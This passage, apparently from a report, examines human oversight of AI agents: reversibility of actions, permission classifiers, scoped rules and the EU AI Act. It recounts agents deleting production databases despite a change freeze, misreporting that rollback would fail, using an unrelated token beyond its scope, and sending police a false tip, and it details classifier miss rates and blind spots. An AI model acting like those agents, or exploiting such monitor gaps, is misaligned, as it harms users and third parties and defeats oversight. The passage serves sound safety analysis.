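Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, apparently the same group as in their work on the burden of review. Of these, 28.5% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence to approve a human-written pull request, and 55.2% said so for an AI-written one. They also said they relied less on test coverage for AI-written code. Someone would find the missing refund by thinking through critical cases. But these are self-reports, and the experiment with labeled changes found no clear effect of knowing that an AI had written the code.

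Limited checking can also be sensible. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* would have checked more in a high-stakes task, but thought "these tasks felt low stakes". A developer in the interviews lets the agent "run wild" when building a prototype for a demonstration. As with approval prompts, when errors are rare, catching one can take hours. That time may be well spent on a company's billing system, but not on a script that someone will run once and throw away.

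### When the work has already taken effect

In the laboratory tasks, the code did nothing outside the experiment, so a participant who found the defect before handing in the work prevented any harm. Pull requests offer similar protection if someone reviews them before the code is deployed. But an agent that can deploy its own code may leave no time for review beforehand, and even a perfect review afterward would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

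Suppose an agent installs the faulty billing code on Friday evening and a developer reviews it on Monday morning. If the system bills 2,000 members a night and one in a hundred has a refund, it will have sent 60 wrong bills over the three nights before the review. The developer can then prevent the next 20 and identify who was overcharged. Whether the company can correct the first 60 depends on how reversible the charges are.

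The most common way to check code is to run it, which can itself cause damage. In the survey *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, 73.3% of respondents checked AI code by running it and looking at the output. This is harmless for a function that only calculates a total, but running `docker system prune -a --volumes --force` to see whether it works deletes the database. To test such a command safely, a person needs a copy of the system on which mistakes don't matter.

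Finding an error in time isn't enough if the system goes ahead anyway. At the startup described in *Who Approved This?*, the engineer approved two agent-built pull requests provided that someone first fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The software recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both were merged without the fix.

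## Can an agent's actions be undone once an error is found?

In July 2025 and April 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of two companies. Both owners recovered their data, one by using a rollback feature that the agent had said wouldn't work, and the other by having to rely on the hosting company. In July 2026, an agent sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip, which nobody could unsend.

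### Restoring and compensating

If an agent edits a file under version control, anyone with access can restore the old version. If it pays the same invoice twice, a refund returns the money, but the bank may keep a fee and both transfers stay in the accounts. If it emails a salary list to a contractor, deleting the message doesn't undo the disclosure once the contractor has read it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes:

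| Class | What recovery takes | For example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a log |
| Restorable | Putting back the recorded earlier state | Editing a tracked file |
| Compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, with a result the owner accepts | Paying twice, if the supplier refunds |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Deleting data that only the hosting company can retrieve |
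| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending private data to an outsider |

An agent's action can be undone exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Even if a log records exactly what an agent deleted, the user may not have permission to restore it.

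Each of these conditions depends on more than the command. Suppose three programmers lose a test database to the same `docker system prune`. One has last night's backup and loses a day of work. Another has a backup that only an administrator can restore, and the administrator is away until Monday. The third doesn't notice the loss until day 31, and the company deletes backups after 30 days.

Even closing a browser tab can be harmless or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsaved drafts and then used each browser's command for reopening them. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting, was gone in all three. (The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.)

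### How an error spreads

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer list on Monday morning. It finds two dental practices called Northgate Dental, one in Austin and one in Dallas, and merges their records as duplicates. The Austin practice normally pays $3,000 a month and the Dallas practice $1,000.

| When someone notices | What has happened by then | What correction takes |
|---|---|---|
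| Monday noon | Only the record has changed | Restore the two records |
| Tuesday | The overnight billing run has emailed Austin an itemized $4,000 invoice | Also cancel the invoice, send two new ones and apologize to both practices |
| Friday | Austin has paid, and a salesperson has added a phone number to the merged record | Also refund $1,000, correct the accounts and find out whose number it is |
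| A month later | Dallas has lost its service and gone to a competitor | Also reopen the account, though Dallas may not come back |

On Monday, the error can be undone. By Tuesday, part of it is permanent, because the Austin customer has seen what the Dallas customer buys. By Friday, Monday's saved copy is risky to use. Restoring the two records from it would delete the new phone number, and restoring the whole customer database would erase four days of changes to every other customer's record.

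An error becomes harder to undo each time another process acts on it. Suppose an agent wrongly merges records in a customer list that a billing run will use at midnight. The error is about as easy to fix at six in the evening as at noon, but much harder at one in the morning, after the run has started. Someone who suspects an error may therefore do best to pause the billing run before investigating, provided they know that it uses the list. If the agent's task was to clean up the list and then send the invoices, only seconds may pass between the bad merge and the email, which leaves almost no time to catch the error while it is still easy to undo.

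### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a Replit agent when the agent deleted his live production database. He had declared a freeze on changes and, as SFist (2025) reports, told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent didn't show him the deletion beforehand, so he had no chance to refuse it. He saw the damage afterwards, along with the agent's description of the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment".

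According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin tried anyway. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". That post and the one announcing the deletion are both dated July 18. (Fortune says he recovered the data manually, but his own post credits the rollback.)

Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin nearly didn't use this working way to recover, because he had relied on the agent to tell him whether the damage was permanent. A supervisor does better to check the product's documentation or ask the company. According to the same documentation, a rollback discards everything done since the checkpoint, including the user's own edits, so Lemkin would have lost more work if he had noticed the deletion a week later.

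PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 25, 2026, its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database the previous afternoon. While working in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used an access token from an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete production data without requiring confirmation.

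An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, so nobody could realistically have interrupted it. The same call to the hosting company, Railway, also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data.

Crane announced on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Railway's explanation that a deletion requested through its API had run immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway already had a feature that delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent's request bypassed it. Railway has since fixed this. Crane couldn't reverse the deletion himself, and he had no means of knowing that Railway's staff would find a way to do so. The recovery came after a 30-hour outage, according to Computing, during which some rental companies couldn't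 operate normally.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips to the police. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen "someone matching the description", although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had been instructed not to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

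Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on October 7, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police had even less chance of noticing. The form had no name or contact details, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026), and the text read like a message from a witness. Officers learned of the tip from Anthropic and then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

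There was nothing to recover, but only because the tip had been marked as spam. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this case and others as having "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay "unacceptable". Both descriptions are fair. If the tip had reached a detective, the same delay could have led to weeks of work on a witness who didn't exist.

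Delay also gives an error time to recur. In other tests, Claude filed 20 visa applications on a US State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one was filed in May and 19 in August, and that the department hadn't processed any of them when they were discovered. If someone had noticed the first application in May, Anthropic might have changed its tests before August. The company has since shut down the testing process behind the false tip, added a validation step, and turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behavior.

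### How many actions can't be undone?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls on its public API appeared irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents make 50,000 calls a day would have 400 irreversible actions daily. Most would be harmless, since Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer, which is usually what the company wants. But if 1% of the 400 were mistakes, the company would make four mistakes a day that it couldn't undo.

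The share also adds up within a single job. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, the chance that a run of *n* calls contains at least one would be

$$1 - 0.992^n$$

If irreversible actions occurred independently, the chance of at least one would be about 8% in 10 calls and 55% in 100. They are probably clustered instead, with none in many coding sessions and dozens in a run that answers customers' emails.

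The small share makes oversight easier, because a person who spends a minute on each of the 400 actions needs less than seven hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 50,000. But this works only if software can identify those 400, which is hard to do from individual calls. Claude judged each call separately to produce the 0.8% figure, so it couldn't account for a backup that the call didn't mention, or for what other people and systems would do with the result. Judged this way, the Northgate merge would probably look like a reversible database edit, while the PocketOS deletion would look irreversible even though the data came back.

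The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the calls came from tests or simulations, so they may have had no real effect. But sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding jobs with many file edits, and software engineering made up almost half of the sample. Agents that mostly handle messages or payments could have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

People don't agree on the labels either. Waghmare and Sufi drew up a draft registry of 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of the 148 tools he rated, his rating matched the registry's for 75 and was more severe for 67. He rated 65 as irreversible, while the registry rated 34 of the 150 that way. Some of the disagreement was over whether to count the people who might see a change before someone reverses it. This isn't an independent test,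 because Sufi helped create the registry and had seen the AI's suggestions, but it suggests how much a count of irreversible actions depends on whether the labeler counts those people.

### What rollback systems restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context (what it has read and concluded) and the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always roll back the context by cutting off the later part of the conversation, but it can only partly roll back the outside changes, depending on the action.

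Restoring an agent's context without its working environment, or the reverse, can cause new errors. If an agent pays an invoice and someone then returns the agent to an earlier point in the conversation, its context no longer includes the payment and it may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and environment together and records what went wrong in earlier attempts. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, which records irreversible effects to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

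Some of these systems let the agent decide when to undo its actions. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool for returning to an earlier state and tells it to use the tool when, for example, recent actions repeat without progress or rest on an assumption it now thinks is wrong. This should help an agent that notices a problem, but an agent that overlooks refunds in a billing program and sees every test pass has no reason to use the tool.

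Other systems compensate for an agent's steps, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order if the work fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which a separate agent can undo. In the Northgate case, such a system might refund Austin, cancel the invoice and then split the record. *POLAR* objects that people can examine such a recovery path only after the actions have run, so they may find out too late that a step cannot really be reversed.

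Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when somebody else has changed a file since the agent edited it. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, using four small text files for each case, and all four files gave the same result:

| What a colleague did after the agent's edit | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
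| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Changed another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Changed the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file for a person to fix | Leaves the file for a person to fix |

Restoring the old copy of the file was the most damaging way to undo a change, yet a check that only compared the file with its original state would have reported success. The same thing happened with databases. When an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the colleague's row.

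The undo command tested in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, goes back one *commit*, or saved set of changes. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so a careful person could restore it, but a supervisor who ran the command and moved on would have made things worse. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest one prevented this error in both tests.

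These were small, artificial cases that Waghmare and Sufi chose to test particular claims about recovery, so they don't show how often rollback works in practice. Nobody else changed the files during the rollback itself, which would have been harder to handle. No outsider had seen the changes, either. If one had, even a perfect merge would have restored the file without undoing the disclosure.

### What incident reports leave out

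Lemkin and Crane posted publicly about their losses, and both recovered their data. Someone with fewer followers might have got less help, or never have published anything. Both also quoted their agents' explanations of their behavior. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and Crane wrote that the agent "confessed in writing". A model produces such explanations afterward, in reply to an upset user, so they are weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

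The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude had got into other organizations' systems. The search found three. It had missed a set of records from tests with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Few companies that use agents could carry out a search on that scale.

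Above all, incident reports can't show how often people catch errors in time. If a user reads `volumeDelete` in an approval prompt and refuses it, the refusal doesn't make the news. Ten published deletions could mean that people and safeguards stopped half of 20 attempts, or 99.9% of 10,000. Hosting companies could narrow this range by publishing how many deletions their customers cancel during a delay like Railway's, and how many of those deletions agents had requested.

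## Which changes make human oversight work better?

Telling the agent exactly what it may act on is a simple change and one of the best supported. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, added one such sentence to each request. Automated checkers in three coding agents approved 8% to 26% of out-of-bounds actions with the sentence, compared with 67% to 92% without it. The evidence for most other remedies is weaker, and few experiments have tested them on people supervising agents.

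| Remedy | What it changes | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approving plans | When the person decides, and about what | 248 people with a simulated assistant |
| Permission classifiers | Who decides on each action | The developer's own data, and an independent test without human supervisors |
| Stated scope | What counts as allowed | Recorded actions from three agents |
| Isolated workspaces | What a mistake can reach | Simulated runs that counted prompts |
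| Questions before approval | How the person thinks about a decision | People choosing food and reviewing writing plans |
| Planted errors, breaks, rotation, practice | The person's alertness and skill | Mostly research on older kinds of automation |

### Approving plans instead of steps

A company can ask people to approve an agent's plan first, and then only the steps that matter most. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching the check to the possible harm. An agent could browse freely with a log for later review, but high-impact actions like transferring money would generally need a preview or explicit approval. The software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already work similarly, adjusting how closely they watch based on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure.

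*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied whether people can judge an assistant's plan. Its 248 participants used an assistant that wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve, correct or replace each action as the assistant reached it, and others could do both or neither.

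The researchers counted a participant's trust as appropriate when the person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one.

| The person could change | Appropriate trust in the plan | Correct final result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 54% |
| The actions | 50% | 53% |
| The plan | 50% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 56% |

Three of the six original plans were flawed, so someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored about 50%. The participants behaved much like that. Their trust was appropriate 75% to 97% of the time on the tasks with sound plans, but only 3% to 27% of the time on the tasks with flawed plans. Editing a plan didn't make people better at telling whether it was right.

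Editing sometimes made the plan worse. In a task about setting alarms, the original plan was correct, and the assistant succeeded 89% to 95% of the time when people left the plan alone. When they could edit it, success fell to between 75% and 82%. Editing helped in a currency exchange task, where the original plan put two transactions into a step that could carry out only one. Nobody got the right result with that plan, but 10% to 13% did when they could change it.

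Involving people during execution helped more consistently. In a travel task, the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 3–6% to 22–23%. The assistant still reached a wrong result in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was perfect. A company that replaces all its action prompts with one plan approval would miss such errors.

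The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. Participants also had to learn an unusual plan format and couldn't revise the plan once execution began. He et al. suggest having the agent simulate the run first, so that people can judge the plan by its results. For the disk cleanup, a person might overlook "remove unused Docker data" in a plan but notice a test database in the simulation's list of deletions.

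Oversight also depends on which decisions the agent brings to the user. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, an agent asked for confirmation before placing an order but chose among several valid options without asking. This frustrated participants, one of whom wanted it to "tell me what are the top 3 choices". Confirmation at checkout comes late if the user mainly cares about which product to buy.

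An agent can also ask for review less often by grouping related changes. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all of it together. This could help reviewers notice problems with actions that look harmless separately, such as copying raw invoices into a file and later emailing that file. Reviewers also don't have to recall the context for every small change. But in a large batch they can miss one bad change among 50 good ones, and neither Mitchell and colleagues' paper nor He and colleagues' experiment tests what batch size people review best.

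### How a permission classifier handles a tool call

A permission classifier removes most routine decisions from the person altogether. Anthropic's March 2026 post explains how the one in Claude Code treats a tool call:

1. Claude Code first lets through calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and calls that match the user's narrow allow-rules. It suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
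2. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those with version control.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier, which is a separate use of a language model. The first stage gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same call again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides.

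The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and it keeps out instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. It also leaves out information the classifier may need. In the disk task, the classifier would receive `docker system prune -a --volumes --force` and the request to free up some space, but no earlier output that might show what the volumes held.

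It would then have to decide whether "free up some space" authorizes deleting stored data. Anthropic instructs it to be strict about this. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of working around the block. It might run the Docker command without `--volumes`, or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If no user is available, it ends the process.

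Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempt missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history.

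Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block about 40 harmless ones. Roughly one block in six would be justified, compared with one refusal in 220 for the human reviewer in the earlier illustration. The other two dangerous actions would be among the almost 10,000 approved ones. Asking a person to reread all of those would recreate the conditions in which people stop looking.

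### Does the classifier reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic's August article compares manual approval with the classifier in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. The rate was lower with the classifier at every level of severity.

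This comparison is closer to ordinary work than the experiment with 1,053 testers, but it doesn't show that the classifier caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Someone about to change a production database may have turned on manual approval for that reason, which would give the manual group more opportunities for serious harm. Anthropic also included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

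Using only flagged sessions adds another problem, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. In this made-up example, the two modes are equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm, all flagged | 63 | 63 |
| All flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

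This could happen if classifier sessions ran longer and gave the safety systems more to flag. Bias in the opposite direction could hide part of a real benefit. The grading model may also have made mistakes, which would distort the comparison if they were more common in one mode. For example, it might have counted a click on "approve" as an explicit request in some cases but not others.

Anthropic could get a much better estimate by assigning the default mode at random to new accounts and counting harm across all their sessions. The estimate would also improve if people graded a sample of those sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

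The same article reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. The models themselves probably explain most of this result, because only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks. The work with Apollo Research, a safety company that attacked the classifier with artificial examples, is more informative about the classifier itself. When Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the environment it protects, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

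### Stating what the agent may touch

The classifiers did far worse when Yang and colleagues tested them on deliberately ambiguous requests. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a certain range but doesn't say whose. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the classifier approves.

During the original runs, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54%, 93% and 80% of such out-of-bounds actions. They blocked permitted actions about as readily as forbidden ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's classifier catching 89% in the experiment with testers, because those commands were supposed to be clearly dangerous, whereas deleting old files is routine unless they belong to somebody else. For 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, neither the request nor the earlier tool results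 contained the rule that the action broke.

The researchers then added the missing rule and had the checkers judge the same actions again. For the file cleanup, the rule limited deletion to Alex's files for one component in the development area.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
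| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Usually a checker that blocks more harmful actions also blocks more harmless ones. With the rule, the checker missed fewer harmful actions and blocked fewer harmless ones, because it no longer had to guess. Without the rule, stronger models didn't reliably help. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one.

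Even with a clear rule, a checker still has to identify an action's target and apply the rule. For example, a command to cancel job 4182 doesn't show who owns the job. In a common test procedure, checkers that were given the rules missed 9% of forbidden actions, but only 2% when they could also read the earlier tool results. Codex's checker, by contrast, sometimes recognized that an action was unauthorized but approved it anyway because the potential damage looked limited.

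The rule also changed what the agents did. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rule included, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code ended with the right result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Preventing the error is better than catching it because it doesn't depend on someone noticing the error.

However, the researchers took their rules from the answer key. Real users have to think of the rules themselves, and the programmer with the full disk left out "keep my database" because it seemed obvious. Yan's experiment suggests that people also avoid deciding in advance. The group that set rules beforehand chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off the decision until the prompt appeared.

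That group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than people who decided on every action, and 14.5 points fewer than an automated reviewer. The automated reviewer therefore blocked about 54%, compared with 60% for people who decided every time. Yan's participants had to set one rule for all spending or all deleting, while the sentences in Yang and colleagues' test applied to a single job. People may find it easier to say "delete only my own files" than to decide whether an agent may ever delete anything. A product could also ask one question about scope before the work starts, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often it would have to ask.

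### Restricted permissions and isolated workspaces

Unlike a written rule, which depends on a model interpreting it correctly, a restricted permission works whatever the model does. If the token that Cursor found at PocketOS had covered only web domains, as its owner intended, the agent couldn't have used it to delete the database.

Restrictions take work to maintain. The person setting them has to predict what the agent will need, and anything they miss stops the job or triggers a permission prompt. *Aegis OS* (2026) examined 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions. A standard list of allowed folders and commands would still have interrupted the user on 28.5% of those calls, or about 154 times per session. Such frequent interruptions give users a strong incentive to add a rule that allows everything.

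An isolated environment, or *sandbox*, lets the agent work freely where its mistakes can't affect anything important. Anthropic describes this as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any task that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. In the disk task, for example, a sandboxed agent could safely practice the cleanup on a copy, but it would need access to the real disk to free space there.

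*Aegis OS* proposes letting the agent change a private copy of the workspace and ask for approval once, before the changes reach the original. In 50 simulated runs of 30 tool calls each, this cut approval prompts by 94%, to one per run. Before approving, the user can discard all the changes without affecting the original.

But that one decision now covers the other 29 steps, and the experiment counted prompts without measuring how many mistakes a person would catch. Programmers doing much the same kind of review overlooked most silent defects in finished code. Isolation is therefore most useful for making errors easy to correct, although it can't stop an agent from sending an email it has permission to send.

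### Making people think before they approve

Designers can also try to improve the decisions people still make. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature, such as a checklist or a required pause, that makes someone think at the moment of decision. The idea comes from fields such as medicine.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, with 199 participants. They looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI made a suggestion with an explanation, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. The comparison groups saw it immediately.

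When the AI was wrong, people followed it 64% of the time in the comparison groups and 48% of the time with a forcing function. The share who identified the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% among people who had no AI, so the forcing functions undid only part of the damage from the bad advice.

Across all questions, accuracy hardly changed, at 56% in the comparison groups and 57% with forcing. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions should have added almost five points, so people must have done about five points worse when the AI was right. These are rounded averages, but they allow a rough estimate of when forcing pays. If *e* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, and all mistakes cost the same, it improves accuracy when

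$$19e > 5(1 - e)$$

which means when more than about one suggestion in five is wrong. Agents' actions are rarely that bad. But if following bad advice costs 100 times as much as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about one in 380. On this estimate, a forced pause makes sense before deleting a production database and wastes time before renaming a file. The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way when errors are rarer, which the prevalence effect makes doubtful.

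People also tended to handle wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore choose a less effective one. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding thought, though they may have needed it least.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step changed or failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

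Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Adding the second question brought no further benefit and may have hurt. Participants still thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so people's preferences were again a poor guide to what worked.

The assumption question suits the disk example well because "What does this step assume about the unused volumes?" draws attention to the mistake, while "Are you sure?" doesn't. But the participants answered it for only five writing tasks, in about an hour. Someone who sees the same question 50 times a day may learn to click through it without thinking, as people do with approval prompts.

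### Keeping supervisors alert and skilled

Mitchell and colleagues collect these and many other remedies in an inventory. Developers would build some into the product, such as having reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's and answer questions before approving high-stakes actions. Companies that use agents would provide others, such as breaks, rotation and regular practice without AI. The inventory draws largely on research about older automation and decision aids, and Mitchell and colleagues call for testing the remedies on agents.

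Planted errors may be the most useful of these, because they measure the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, which companies usually don't know. A company could occasionally show a reviewer a harmful command in place of the real one, as Anthropic's experimenters did, so that approving it does no damage. Reviewers would also see harmful actions more often, which could keep them attentive.

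Estimating a reviewer's catch rate precisely takes time because it requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches six of ten, their true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 70%. A team could get a precise estimate sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but then it wouldn't learn which individuals need help. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the planted errors instead of the real ones.

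Breaks and shifts address fatigue, which explained only a small part of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. Breaks may help people more if they start the day reviewing carefully.

Rotation and practice without AI are meant to preserve skill. A team might have each programmer do some of its maintenance by hand every month, so that somebody still knows what `--volumes` deletes. This uses up part of the time that the agent was supposed to save, and the benefit is uncertain because the studies of doctors disagree about how much skill people lose.

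The inventory also includes monitoring the reviewers, for example by checking whether they take less time while approving as much as before. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance, and that people may adapt to the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the company tracks reading time can leave a prompt open without reading it.

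Another proposal is to give oversight to someone who doesn't benefit when the agent's work goes ahead. A bank could do this for large payments, but it isn't practical for an individual programmer, who is usually the user, the reviewer and the person with the deadline.

### Should machines approve, or should people's work change?

Anthropic argues that a classifier should handle routine approvals because people already click through the prompts and a machine doesn't get tired. Mitchell and colleagues would redesign the work so that people can still judge it, since doing oversight badly also makes people worse at it. They don't think better tools will be enough. They argue that explanations can increase unwarranted trust and that no interface fixes a session that lasts too long.

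Those are good objections to giving people more to read. The trace display experiment supports the first one, because the new display left people more confident about the errors they missed. But a classifier gives the user nothing to read, so neither objection shows that it would do worse than a person on routine commands.

Mitchell and colleagues also dispute the claim that well-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such models, and that training on human approval can't produce them if the people approving have stopped paying attention. Anthropic doesn't rely on that claim here, since it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes.

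In practice, the two approaches overlap a good deal. The inventory includes automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, which let people focus on the decisions that need their attention. Classifiers recognize dangerous commands better than most people do, but they do badly when the danger depends on something the user never mentioned, such as whose files matter, which often only the user knows. This evidence suggests that people could spend less time approving commands and more time stating limits, choosing between real alternatives and checking the few actions that could do lasting harm.

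A company that relies on a classifier loses the chance that someone will notice a problem no rule describes, and a blind spot in the classifier affects every user at once. Redesigning the work instead slows it down, takes staff time, and may annoy users, and researchers have hardly measured its benefits with agents.

The two approaches conflict most over how much practice users get. A classifier takes over the routine decisions that might have taught people what their agent normally does. When it has blocked three actions in a row and Claude Code prompts the user, that prompt deserves close attention because something unusual is probably happening. But the user may not have answered a prompt for weeks and may have spent the past hour doing something else. Anthropic's two posts explain when the user has to take over again, but not how the user can stay ready to do so.

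## What do laws on human oversight require, and who is responsible when it fails?

The EU's AI Act will require some AI systems to have human supervisors who can understand, override and stop them. Most of these duties start in December 2027. They depend mainly on what a system is for, so they will apply to an agent that ranks job applicants but probably not to one that can delete a company's database while clearing a disk.

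### What a supervisor must be able to do

Article 14 of the act applies to *providers*, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build the necessary measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the text as amended to July 2026.

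Suppose a company has 400 applicants for 10 interview places. Its agent reads the applications, ranks them, and emails invitations and rejections. Article 14 lists five things that the system must enable its supervisor to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

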